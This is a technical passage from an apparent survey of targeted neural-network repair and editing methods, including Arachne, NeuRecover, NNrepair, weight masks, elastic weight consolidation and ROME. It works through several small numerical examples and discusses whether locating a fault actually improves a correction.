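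A decomposition can add up exactly to the original weights and still split one mechanism in two, or merge two that usually occur together. The experiments in both papers used small networks and were designed to recover mechanisms, so they do not show whether the parts would be better targets for correcting an error.

### Arachne: a repair with about five weights

Arachne, a repair tool by Sohn and colleagues, uses both gradients and contributions to find the responsible weights. It was tested on small image classifiers for Fashion-MNIST (clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Arachne changes only weights in the last layer, because changes closer to the input are likely to affect more of the network's behaviour. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, that layer has 40,960 weights, or 4,096 for each of the ten classes.

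Arachne first ranks these weights by their gradients on the faulty inputs and keeps the top 20 for each input. It then computes each candidate's forward contribution and keeps the Pareto front, the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. In the three-weight example, ignoring signs, C stays because of its gradient of 10, and A and B stay because of their contributions of 4. A fourth weight with a gradient of 5 and a contribution of 2 would drop out, because C beats it on both. Using the Pareto front avoids having to decide how much each measure should count. With five faulty inputs, Arachne selected about five weights on average.

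To find new values for the selected weights, Arachne uses particle swarm optimisation, a search method that needs no gradients. It starts with 100 random sets of values, drawn to resemble the other weights in the layer. In each round, every set moves towards a mixture of the best values it has tried itself and the best that any set has tried. Arachne scores each set by

(N_patched + 1) / (L_wrong + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (L_right + 1)

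N_patched is the number of faulty inputs that the network now gets right, and N_intact is how many of 200 previously correct inputs it still gets right. L_wrong and L_right are the losses on the faulty and previously correct inputs, included so that progress counts even when no answer changes. The search ends after 100 rounds, or after ten in a row without improvement.

Sohn and colleagues first gave Arachne one misclassified training image at a time, with 30 attempts per dataset. It corrected the error in 20% of runs on Fashion-MNIST, 63% on GTSRB and 37% on CIFAR-10. Choosing the weights by gradient alone lowered the success rate to 33% on GTSRB and 23% on CIFAR-10, and choosing them at random never corrected the error.

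The random control is weaker than it looks. Sohn and colleagues describe it as choosing one weight per faulty input, so it chooses only one here, while the Pareto front can contain several. A random weight in the last layer is also unlikely to help. To correct a cat misclassified as a dog, the search has to raise the "cat" score or lower the "dog" score, and only a fifth of the last-layer weights in the CIFAR-10 classifier affect either score. A better control would randomly draw as many weights from that fifth as the Pareto front contains. The experiment shows that Arachne finds weights that can correct the error, but not that those weights caused it.

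Arachne also often selected the same weights for the same kind of mistake. Over 30 runs on the most common CIFAR-10 mistake, cats classified as dogs, it selected 86 different weights, compared with about 160 if no two runs had overlapped. For random mixtures of mistakes, it selected 145. Some overlap is to be expected, because every cat classified as a dog produces large error signals at the same two outputs, so the overlap doesn't show that these weights are at fault.

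### What Arachne corrected and what it broke

Given five of the cat images that the network had classified as dogs, Arachne reduced the number of such mistakes by 27.5% on the training data and 21.3% on the test data, so the correction also worked on new images. On average, it corrected 106 test images, 90 of them cats, but made the network misclassify 98 that it had previously classified correctly, 51 of them dogs. The patch mostly moved the boundary between the two classes, and Sohn and colleagues accept that Arachne shifts the network's priorities without teaching it anything new.

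Sohn and colleagues compared Arachne with retraining all the weights on the same five faulty and 200 correct images. Retraining gave higher overall accuracy but broke more correct answers, and the damage extended to cars, deer and horses. On the CIFAR-10 test data, retraining corrected 549 answers and broke 452. For each answer broken, retraining corrected 1.2 and Arachne 1.1. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 1.2 and 0.8. Arachne was less disruptive because it changed fewer answers, but its ratio of corrections to broken answers was no better. They also call their retraining method too simplistic, so a more careful one might do better.

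Small losses in accuracy add up over repeated repairs. The researchers used Arachne to try to correct 20 mistakes made by a fully trained CIFAR-10 classifier, one after another, keeping each successful patch. Arachne corrected 15 of them. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98.9% on the training data and from 72.3% to 70.0% on images held back for validation.

A later version, *Arachne Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, replaces the particle swarm with differential evolution, another search method that needs no gradients. Its patches also corrected an average of 61.3% of the unseen misbehaviour, compared with 10.2% for a competing repair tool. This is evidence that the patches generalise, but it doesn't show an advantage over fine-tuning, because the comparison is with another repair tool.

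### Leaving out weights that correct answers need

Arachne chooses its weights using only the faulty inputs. The correct ones come in later, when the search scores new values. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NEURECOVER*, argue that this makes damage likely, because a weight can matter just as much to answers that are already right. Their tool, NeuRecover, uses two saved copies of the network, one from the end of training and one from a pass through the data earlier. It looks for inputs that got worse between the copies (right, then wrong) and inputs that improved (wrong, then right), and selects

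(B_worse ∩ F_worse) ∩ D, minus (B_improved ∩ F_improved)

B is the list of weights with the largest gradients, F is the list with the largest forward contributions, and D is the list that changed most between the copies. The symbol ∩ means that a weight must be on both lists. NeuRecover therefore selects weights that changed a lot and matter for the inputs that got worse, then drops those that matter for the inputs that improved. Of the network's correct answers, this protects only those that recently became correct.

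NeuRecover also scores candidate values differently. Arachne counts corrected and broken inputs, so its results depend heavily on how many of each the trainer supplies. NeuRecover uses the fraction of each group instead. Tokui and colleagues tested these changes on nine combinations of network and dataset, with the following average results:

| Version | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
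|---|---|---|
| Full NeuRecover | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| Without dropping weights that matter for improved inputs | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| With Arachne's scoring of candidate values | 23.6% | 15.6% |

Dropping the shared weights reduced the damage, but scoring candidate values reduced it much more. Both changes also reduced the number of corrections.

The same trade-off appears when the target is a single kind of mistake. In one CIFAR-10 network, NeuRecover corrected 4.6% of the cats classified as dogs and broke 0.5% of the right answers across all classes. The researchers' own version of Arachne corrected 33.2% and broke 3.7%, while retraining corrected 17.3% and broke 4.9%. Retraining here meant training a new network from scratch with extra data, rather than fine-tuning.

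Companies don't always keep earlier copies of a network. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2023) used a simpler rule that needs only the current copy. It selects weights with large gradients and contributions on inputs the network gets wrong, and excludes those with large gradients and contributions on inputs it gets right. They tried 66 combinations of settings, with ten runs each, on a network that sorts photographs of cars into seven classes. When they required that every right answer in the training and test data stay right, the method corrected very few errors, such as zero or one. Some settings left the weights almost unchanged. A related approach for language models ranks memory slots by how much more the correction uses them than ordinary text does.

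### Masks, and why they can go stale

The most direct way to confine an update is a mask, a list of ones and zeros that says which weights may change. The training step becomes

Δwᵢ = −η Mᵢgᵢ

where η is the learning rate, gᵢ is the gradient and Mᵢ is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for a frozen one. With Adam, the trainer has to apply the mask to the finished step and not just to the gradient, because the running average of earlier gradients can keep a weight moving after its current gradient has become zero. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. Masks can cover whole components as well as single weights. Some researchers learn the mask by training it, and others use gradient routing, which applies different masks to different training data.

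A mask keeps the frozen weights' values fixed, but the behaviour they support can still change. If updating a selected weight changes the activations that reach a frozen weight, the frozen weight's contribution to the output changes too. A successful masked update also doesn't show that the mask was well chosen, since Adewuyi and colleagues got good results with random masks.

The best choice of weights can also change during training. Wang, Qi and Xu (2025), in *LoSiA*, fine-tuned language models on mathematics, programming and general instructions while updating only a small subnetwork. They score each weight by the product of its value and its gradient, with an approximate correction for the curvature of the loss. They multiply a running average of this score by a measure of how much the score varies between batches. In each weight matrix, they choose an eighth of the inputs and an eighth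 of the outputs and train all the weights that connect them, or about 1.6% of most matrices. Finding the best such block would take too long, so they choose the inputs with the highest total scores and then the best outputs for those inputs. They also try the reverse order and keep the better result.

Some neurons stayed in the selection throughout training, but many others entered or left it, so LoSiA repeats the selection for each layer at regular intervals. On Llama 2 7B, its average score on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge) was 44.81. Keeping the first selection throughout training lowered the average to 43.29, and selecting neurons by gradient size instead of LoSiA's own measure lowered it to 43.94. These differences are modest, but they suggest that keeping the first selection hurt performance at least as much as using a simpler measure.

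LoSiA selects weights that are useful for learning a task, so it doesn't test whether they were responsible for an error. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with LoSiA on five tasks in sequence, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by 3.5 points on average, compared with 8.0 for LoRA, a common method that freezes the model and trains small added matrices. The comparison didn't include a random subnetwork of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing the right weights.

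### Solving for the new values

A researcher can write down conditions that the corrected network must meet and have a program solve for the changes to the selected weights, instead of training them. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) does this for image classifiers. One version sets conditions on the last layer's scores, and another on an earlier layer, where the researchers look for patterns of active and inactive neurons that usually accompany a correct answer. If a neuron breaks the pattern on a misclassified input, its incoming weights become candidates for repair. NNrepair selects the candidates whose average contribution, ignoring signs, is most above their average on correctly classified inputs when the network makes a mistake.

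Usman and colleagues illustrate this with a small network in which a neuron is active on a faulty input when it should be inactive. The neuron receives two activations, 2.5 and 2.75, through weights of 2 and −1.5. Its total is 5 − 4.125 = 0.875, and it has to be zero or less for the neuron to stay inactive. The second weight has the higher suspicion score, so NNrepair looks for a change δ with

5 + (−1.5 + δ) × 2.75 ≤ 0

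Any δ below about −0.32 meets this condition. Each correct input adds its own condition, and the program finds that δ = −0.4 satisfies them all.

When NNrepair solves the conditions for the last layer, every input used in them is guaranteed to get the right answer. The guarantee doesn't cover other inputs, and adding more inputs makes the problem harder to solve. The last-layer repairs used five faulty inputs, five correct ones and five weights per class, because larger numbers often left the conditions with no solution. NNrepair solved the problem separately for each class and then combined the results.

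Ordinary accuracy rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. NNrepair did better on a classifier of handwritten digits that the researchers had deliberately trained to label any image with a white square in the corner as "7". Accuracy on images with the square rose from 10.4% to 55.9%, while accuracy on normal images fell by 3.1 points. A similar repair to a CIFAR-10 classifier raised accuracy on images with the square by only 3.8 points. The digit classifier may have gained more because one visible mark caused all the errors.

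### Penalties in place of a hard limit

A mask treats a weight as either free or frozen. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), makes it more costly to change a weight the more an earlier task depends on it. The trainer minimises

L_new + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new examples, wᵢ* is the value of weight i before the correction, and Fᵢ is that weight's Fisher information on the earlier task. The constant λ sets the importance of the earlier task relative to the new one. The method must store an old value and a Fisher value for every weight, and it protects only the abilities that the model uses on the earlier task's data.

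In the two-weight unit from the previous section, the inputs are 2 and 1, and the output is too high by 1. Gradient descent lowers the weights by 0.4 and 0.2. If the first weight has a Fisher information of 4 and the second has 1, the exact correction with the smallest penalty lowers them by 0.25 and 0.5. The second weight now changes more because the old task depends on it less, even though the error is less sensitive to it. The penalty reduces changes to important weights, but it doesn't identify which weight was wrong.

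### ROME's rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues took the protection of other behaviour further in ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes a single fact by rewriting one weight matrix. Causal tracing had pointed them to the middle feed-forward layers, and they treat the second matrix in such a layer as a memory. The list of activations that enters the matrix acts as a key, and the list that comes out is the value stored under that key. The edit is

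W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

W is the old matrix and W′ is the new one. The key k* represents the subject, such as the Space Needle. To find it, ROME places several different texts before the subject and averages the activations at the subject's last token. The value v* is an output that would make the model give the new answer, such as "Paris". ROME finds it by gradient descent on the output itself, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about what the subject is. No weights change during this step.

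The difference v* − Wk* is the gap between the desired output and the current one. C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Each of its entries is the average product of two incoming activations over a large sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying k* by the inverse of C reduces the change along directions common among ordinary keys. The denominator is a number that scales the edit so that the new matrix maps k* to exactly v*. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of changes. This matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name.

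For a single output, ROME's formula generalises Widrow's. If C has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, C⁻¹k* equals k* and the two formulas are the same. If the diagonal entries are instead 4 and 1, with zeros elsewhere, the changes in the two-weight example are again −0.25 and −0.5. The off-diagonal entries of C record which activations tend to occur together, information that elastic weight consolidation discards by giving each weight a separate penalty. Of all the changes that make the matrix map k* to v*, ROME's has the smallest average squared effect on the layer's output for the sampled keys.

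This protection holds only on average, so the edit can still greatly change the output for a rare key that closely resembles k*. ROME confines the correction to one matrix and one direction of input, but it doesn't single out individual weights as responsible. In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix has about ten million weights, and almost all of them can change.

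## When should a targeted update carry over to new prompts?

Correcting the output on one prompt can change the output on another only through weights that affect both. For one small training step, a formula gives the size of this change. It also shows when limiting the step to a few weights should help or do harm.

### How a step on one prompt changes another

Let f(x) be the network's output on prompt x, reduced to a single number such as the score for "no" minus the score for "the". If the output should be y, the error is e = f(x) − y. The symbol ∇f(x) stands for a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the output on x changes with that weight. With squared loss, ½e², the gradient is e∇f(x), so a masked step of gradient descent changes the weights by

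Δw = −η · e · M∇f(x)

Here η is the learning rate and M is the mask, as before. To find the effect on another prompt x′, we multiply each weight's change by the sensitivity of the output on x′ to that weight, and add the products:

change in f(x′) ≈ −η · e · ∇f(x′)ᵀ M ∇f(x)

The part after e is the overlap between the two prompts, which is the sum, over the selected weights, of each weight's effect on x′ times its effect on x. With an error of 2, a learning rate of 0.01 and an overlap of 5, the output on x′ falls by 0.1. If the overlap is negative, the output on x′ moves in the opposite direction from the output on x, and if it is zero, the output on x′ doesn't change.

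Language models score every token in their vocabulary, so the overlap becomes a table with a row and a column for each token. Researchers call the table without a mask the empirical neural tangent kernel. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, multiplies this unmasked table by the error signals on the training prompt and by a factor that turns changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. The paper considers only the first token of each answer, because whole answers make the calculation much more complex.

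The formula leaves out effects that grow with the square of the step size, so it is less accurate for larger steps. The overlap can also change as the network learns. According to *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), it stays almost constant in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and very small learning rates, but not in general. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, found the overlap relatively stable in a network trained on handwritten digits. For language models, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence for the weaker claim that the relative influence of one prompt on others stays roughly the same during fine-tuning.

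*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier studies assumed fine-tuning stays close to a linear approximation without measuring how close. The approximation may be less accurate for masked updates than for full ones, because masked updates often need larger steps to make the same correction.

### When a mask helps

Freezing weights weakens the correction on x as well as its effects elsewhere, so a fair comparison must keep the correction on x constant. The share of that correction that reaches x′ is the overlap between x and x′ divided by the overlap of x with itself.

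Consider a network with three weights that all affect the corrected prompt equally. One of them also affects prompts with the same fault, another affects unrelated prompts, and the last affects only this prompt's particular wording. If every effect has a size of 1, the shares are:

| Weights that may change | Share reaching a prompt with the same fault | Share reaching an unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|
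| All three | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Only the weight shared with the same fault | 1 | 0 |
| Only the weight shared with unrelated prompts | 0 | 1 |
| Only the weight for this wording | 0 | 0 |

The best mask keeps the update's overlap with prompts that share the fault and removes its overlap with other prompts. A mask that removes both overlaps would do just as well on a test for forgetting, but the model would learn nothing beyond the one prompt.

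A random mask should make little difference to these shares. If it keeps 1% of the weights, it keeps about 1% of every overlap on average, including the overlap of x with itself, and a learning rate 100 times higher makes up for the smaller step. This may explain why Adewuyi and colleagues' random 1% masks could match full training at learning rates at least 100 times higher, although those runs used reinforcement learning and not squared loss. A targeted mask can carry a correction further than a full update only if it keeps a larger fraction of the corrected prompt's overlap with prompts that share the fault than of its overlap with itself.

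Freezing weights can create interference. In the earlier illustration of Widrow's formula, correcting the output on inputs (1, 1) left the output on (1, −1) unchanged only when both weights moved, because their terms in the overlap, 1 and −1, cancelled. Large networks have many more terms that could cancel, so a trainer can't assume that updating fewer weights causes less interference.

*Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) describes weaknesses in two common ways of choosing which weights to update. Updating weights with large gradients on the new task can cause forgetting, because those weights may also represent concepts the model needs for its original task. Updating weights that hardly matter to the original model is safer, but those weights may not matter to the new task either. The paper reports that large gradients tend to occur at small weights, which partly reconciles the two approaches.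 It recommends updating the smallest weights, without trying to identify which weights caused an error.

With real prompts, the two kinds of overlap may be hard to separate. Lowering the score for "no" after "6 girls were absent, but" should help with other problems where the model loses track of a calculation at that point. But it could also hurt a sentence such as "They searched the house, but no one was there", where "no" is right. If the same weights raise "no" in both sentences, a mask over those weights can't correct the first without harming the second. The trainer would need to change weights that respond to the arithmetic.

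### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

A unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1. On input (1, 1), it gives 2, but the correct answer is 1. The full update lowers both weights equally, to (0.5, 0.5). An update targeted at w₂ changes the weights to (1, 0). Both updates correct the output to 1, so seeing how their outputs differ requires testing new inputs.

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) test one weight each. Under the full update, half of the correction reaches each of them. Under the targeted update, all of it reaches (0, 1) and none reaches (1, 0). Whether that is good depends on the true weights, meaning the ones that would give the right answer on every input. The table shows the sum of the squared errors on the two tests:

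| True weights | No correction (1, 1) | Full update (0.5, 0.5) | Update targeted at w₂ (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If w₂ was the faulty weight, targeting it corrects the model on both tests. If w₁ was faulty, targeting w₂ is worse than making no correction, because it keeps the fault and damages a good weight. When just one of the weights is faulty and the diagnosis is right with probability p, the targeted update has an expected error of 2(1 − p), compared with 0.5 for the full update. Targeting therefore has the lower expected error only if the diagnosis is right more than 75% of the time.

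The threshold depends on how we measure error. If we add up absolute errors, the full update always has an error of 1 and the targeted update has an error of 0 or 2, so the threshold drops to 50%. Squared error penalises a few large mistakes more heavily than many small ones, which favours spreading the correction. The better measure depends on the task. The size of an error may matter when predicting a price, but it doesn't matter in the final answer to an arithmetic problem.

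With squared error, an unsure trainer can also do better than either update by moving each weight in proportion to the probability that it is at fault. If the trainer is 75% confident that the fault is in w₂, they would lower w₂ by 0.75 and w₁ by 0.25. The expected error is then 0.375, compared with 0.5 for both the full and the targeted update. This supports soft limits on how far weights move, as long as the limits reflect the evidence about which weight is at fault. Elastic weight consolidation instead bases its limits on how much an earlier task depends on each weight.

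Spreading the correction across all the weights helps less when there are more of them. In a unit with 100 weights of 1, one of which should be 0, the full update on an input of all ones lowers each weight by 0.01. If we then test each weight separately, the sum of squared errors falls from 1 to just 0.99. Targeting the right weight brings it to 0, and targeting a wrong one raises it to 2. Targeting therefore does better on average only if it picks the right weight more than 50.5% of the time. This threshold is lower than before but much harder to reach, because a random guess would be right only 1% of the time.

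A single mistake doesn't show which weight is at fault. On input (1, 1), both weights have the same gradient and the same contribution, and setting either to zero corrects the output. Choosing the update with the smallest sum of absolute changes doesn't help, because the sum is 1 whether the correction goes to w₁, to w₂ or is split between them. If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), both weights are faulty, so the full update is exactly right and both targeted updates are wrong.

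More mistakes can help determine which weight to correct. If the unit also gives 1 on input (0, 1) when it should give 0, only w₂ has a gradient on both mistakes. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* for image classifiers trained on several domains, which can differ in style, background or camera angle. Their method selects weights with large gradients in every domain, then drops those whose gradients vary most across domains. A weight that matters only to one domain's mistakes is a poor candidate for a correction meant to hold in all of them.

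However, a second example also lets a full update reach the true weights without a diagnosis, as with the two-weight unit earlier. Targeting's potential advantage is largest when examples are scarce, but that is also when the diagnosis is least reliable.

### Learning when few inputs matter

Learning theorists have studied how many examples it takes to single out a few relevant inputs among many. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, considered a program that predicts yes or no from *n* yes-or-no attributes and is then given the correct answer. The correct answer is yes if at least one of *k* particular attributes is present, but the program is not told which *k*.

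His algorithm, Winnow, starts with a weight of 1 for each attribute. It adds the weights of the attributes that are present and predicts yes if the total exceeds *n*/2. It doubles those weights if it wrongly predicts no, and sets them to zero if it wrongly predicts yes. This version of Winnow makes at most 2*k* log₂*n* + 2 mistakes, whatever the order of the examples.

When Winnow makes a mistake and the right answer is yes, at least one relevant attribute is present, so each doubling step doubles at least one relevant weight. No weight can exceed *n*, because Winnow doubles a weight only when it is *n*/2 or less. Each of the *k* relevant weights can therefore double at most log₂*n* times, so there are at most *k* log₂*n* doubling steps. When the right answer is no, all the attributes that are present are irrelevant, so Winnow never sets a relevant weight to zero. The weights total *n* at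 the start, each doubling step adds at most *n*/2, and each zeroing step removes at least *n*/2. There can therefore be at most two more zeroing steps than doubling steps, and adding the two limits proves the bound.

The perceptron, an older algorithm, adds or subtracts a constant from the weights of the attributes that are present. Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer (1997) proved in *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow* that this can lead to far more mistakes than Winnow makes. Their result covers every additive algorithm, which is one whose weights always equal the starting weights plus some combination of the examples seen so far. An adversary who chooses the examples can force any such algorithm to make at least (*n* + *k* − 1)/2 mistakes. With *n* = 1,026 attributes and *k* = 3, that is 514 mistakes, compared with at most 62 for Winnow. The basic perceptron can do much worse than other additive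 algorithms, with at least 6,144 mistakes.

Winnow and the perceptron both change only the weights of attributes that are present, so they have the same mask at every step, but they divide the change among those weights differently. Because Winnow doubles weights, one that has already grown gains more than one that has not, and the change gradually concentrates on the attributes that earlier mistakes support. This is evidence for concentrating a correction over many examples, but not for picking a few weights after one mistake and freezing the rest.

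Winnow's advantage over the perceptron also depends on how many attributes are relevant. Kivinen and colleagues tested both algorithms on random examples. With 20 relevant attributes, doubling the total number of attributes from 200 to 400 had very little effect on Winnow but caused the perceptron to make many more mistakes. Winnow's advantage shrank as the share of relevant attributes grew, and when most were relevant, the perceptron did at least as well.

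These guarantees don't transfer directly to deep networks. Winnow has one layer, its inputs don't depend on its weights, and one fixed rule gives the right answer to every example. In a deep network, changing an early weight also changes the activations that later weights receive. Winnow can safely set weights to zero because, under its rule, every attribute present on a "no" example is irrelevant. When a language model gives a wrong answer, we can't conclude that the active weights are irrelevant.

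### Penalties that favour a few weights

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) compares two penalties that keep weights small in logistic regression, a one-layer model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of their squares and tends to leave many small weights. If a few of the *n* inputs are enough to predict the answer well, the number of training examples that L1 needs grows only logarithmically with *n*. That number also depends on other quantities, including how many inputs are relevant and the accuracy required.

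Logistic regression with L2 is rotationally invariant, which means that rotating all the training and test examples in the same way doesn't change its predictions. A rotation replaces each input with a mixture of the inputs while preserving lengths and angles, so a rotationally invariant algorithm doesn't favor a rule that uses one input over a rule that uses a mixture of all of them. Ng proved that for any such algorithm there is a problem in which a single input determines the answer, but the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. In his experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant input, the L1 version kept a low error rate even with 1,000 inputs, while the L2 version's error rate rapidly approached 50%, the rate for random guessing.

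This result has a close parallel in correcting a linear model trained on squared error. Subtracting the old model's output from the right answers leaves only the change in the weights to be learned. An L1 penalty on that change favours corrections that alter few weights. If the fault lies in only a few weights, scaling with the logarithm of *n* rather than *n* itself makes a large difference. Going from a thousand weights to nine billion multiplies the logarithm by a little over three, but *n* by nine million. L1 still needs a set of examples to find the relevant weights.

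Ng counts multilayer networks trained by backpropagation as rotationally invariant, but only if their starting weights come from a distribution that favours no direction, as some random ones do. A pretrained model doesn't meet this condition, because its weights favour some directions over others, as the rotation test by Zhu and colleagues showed. Adam also breaks the symmetry by rescaling each weight separately. The lower bound therefore doesn't show that full fine-tuning of a language model needs a number of examples proportional to its billions of weights.

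The favourable result for L1 may not carry over to language models either. It concerns a one-layer model whose training problem can be solved reliably, and it assumes that a solution with few relevant inputs exists. A correction to a language model may involve few components but change millions of weights within them. It may also be simple only as a combination of directions, as with ROME's rank-one edit, which changes almost every weight in a matrix. An L1 penalty on individual weights would be a poor fit for such corrections because it favours changing few weights.

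### Why fewer trainable weights can mean more stability

A newer argument concerns fine-tuning itself. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, studied stability, which measures how much the result of training depends on any single example. To measure it, a researcher removes one example from the training set, trains again, and records how much the loss on that example changes. The average change over examples and training sets is at most

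2ρ² / ((Λ + 2(1 − p))n)

*n* is the number of training examples, and *p* is the share of weights that may change. The constant ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the weights move. Λ is the smallest curvature of the training loss at the solution, which measures how sharply the loss rises in its flattest direction. The bound assumes that removing an example moves the solution only slightly and that the solution is at a minimum of the training loss, judging by the curvature there.

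A smaller p lowers the bound, which also lowers the bound on the gap between the average loss on the training examples and on new ones. Intuitively, a model that depends little on any one example is less likely to have memorised it. But stability alone isn't enough, because a model with every weight frozen is perfectly stable and never learns the correction. Fu and colleagues therefore expect the error on new examples to fall at first as the trainer freezes more weights, then rise once too few trainable weights remain to fit the data.

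The derivation shows why choosing the responsible weights doesn't improve the bound. Fu and colleagues replace the hard freeze with a penalty on the squared change in each frozen weight, then average this penalty over random masks in which every weight has the same probability p of being free. The averaged penalty on each weight is (1 − p) times its squared change, which doesn't depend on which weights are free. A mask that contains all the faulty weights therefore gets the same bound as a mask of the same size that contains none of them, if ρ and Λ are the same. The proof covers only the averaged penalty, not training with any one mask.

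The bound also gives little guidance on how small the mask should be. Λ can be zero in networks where rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, because the loss is then flat in some directions. In that case, the bound is 2ρ²/*n* with half the weights free, 1.01ρ²/*n* with 1% free and 1.0001ρ²/*n* with 0.01% free. It grows without limit as the free fraction p approaches 1, so the theorem provides no guarantee for a full update, but this is not evidence that full updates generalise badly.

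Fu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on seven language tasks. In their main comparison, full fine-tuning averaged 74.78 and training a random 0.5% of the weights averaged 74.55, although they write that even random selection outperformed full fine-tuning. Training the 0.5% of weights with the largest gradients raised the average to 77.12. The random and gradient-based selections trained the same number of weights, so that number can't explain the gap between them.

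Fu and colleagues justify choosing large gradients with a separate calculation. If a weight has gradient g and the loss has curvature h in that direction, moving the weight by −g/h lowers the loss by g²/(2h), as long as the curvature stays constant and the weights don't interact. The best weights to update are therefore those with the largest g²/h. Calculating h for every weight takes a lot of compute, so they use one upper limit for all of them, which reduces the rule to picking the largest gradients. This is the same as the sensitivity test, so it can still miss the faulty weight.

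*Beyond LoRA* (2026) extends an earlier result that bounded only the generalisation error of the update, with the original weights held fixed. The new bound covers the whole fine-tuned model and includes the error of the original weights, the error of the update, and terms for how the two interact. The paper assumes that very large losses are rare, and its more specific bounds add assumptions about the number format, the size of the fine-tuning dataset and the dimensions of the layers. None of these assumptions identifies which weights are faulty. If generalisation depends on which weights are updated, and not only on how many, the effect would plausibly appear in the interaction terms.

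Pan and colleagues' bound depends more directly on which weights are selected. It replaces Λ with the smallest gradient in each training domain, so selecting weights with large gradients in every domain lowers the bound. But the theorem uses gradients after fine-tuning, when training has pushed the average gradient of the selected weights towards zero, whereas their method selects weights by their gradients in the original model.

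Their bound also covers domains unseen in training, so it is more relevant to new prompts than a bound that covers only more examples of the same kind. It adds a term for how much the distribution of two models' disagreements can differ between the training domains and the unseen one. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer can't easily reduce this term directly, because the unseen domain isn't available during training. If a correction to school arithmetic has to hold in chemistry problems, this term may be the largest part of the bound.

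## Does locating a fault improve the correction?

If a trainer locates some weights, trains only those and gets a better model, the result shows only that training those weights was enough to improve it. To find out whether locating them helped, the trainer has to repeat the training with the same examples and loss, once on an equal number of random weights and once on all the weights. If training the located weights works better than training all of them but only as well as training random ones, the benefit came from training fewer weights. If it works better than training random weights but no better than training all of them, the search found useful weights but was unnecessary.

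Each run also needs its own learning rate. At the same learning rate, a mask that selects large gradients corrects the prompt more per step than a random mask of the same size does. The random mask therefore needs a higher rate to make the same correction, and will look worse than it is if both use the same one. The random weights should come from the same layers and kinds of component as the located ones. Arachne's random control drew a single weight from a layer where most weights could not have corrected the error. Most of the experiments below lack at least one of the three runs.

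### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where ROME edits a model, and the edits worked well. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing could predict that success. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back when they restored the activations around each layer. They then used ROME to replace the fact with a false one, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, and repeated the edit at nine layers. ROME changes a matrix of the same size in each layer, so the number of trainable weights stayed constant.

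Hase and colleagues found little evidence that edits work better at layers where restoration has a larger effect during tracing. The correlation between restoration effect and edit success was close to zero in most layers of GPT-J, and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default. When they predicted edit success by regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

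ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. So Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods: fine-tuning one layer, fine-tuning five adjacent layers, and MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-style edit over several layers. They applied all four methods to five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening a fact the model already knew.

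Across these 20 combinations, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation once the layer was known. The maximum came from training five layers so that the model gave the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task of little practical use that the researchers designed to resemble causal tracing. For erasing a fact, tracing added at most 0.3 percentage points. When the researchers strengthened a known fact by fine-tuning one layer, the choice of layer explained only 38.3% of the variation, and tracing explained only one percentage point of the rest.

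The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a method that locates facts by setting activations to zero. Tracing was no more useful for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. This weakens the objection that most facts are spread over so many layers that every edit changes part of the fact.

Tracing also poorly predicted how well edits generalised and how much they interfered with other facts. When ROME replaced facts, adding the tracing result to the layer explained a further 2.4 percentage points of the variation in how well edits carried over to paraphrases. The paraphrases kept the exact wording of the subject, so this was an easy test of generalisation. The layer and the tracing result together explained only 1.5% of the variation in how much edits affected similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit about Paris.

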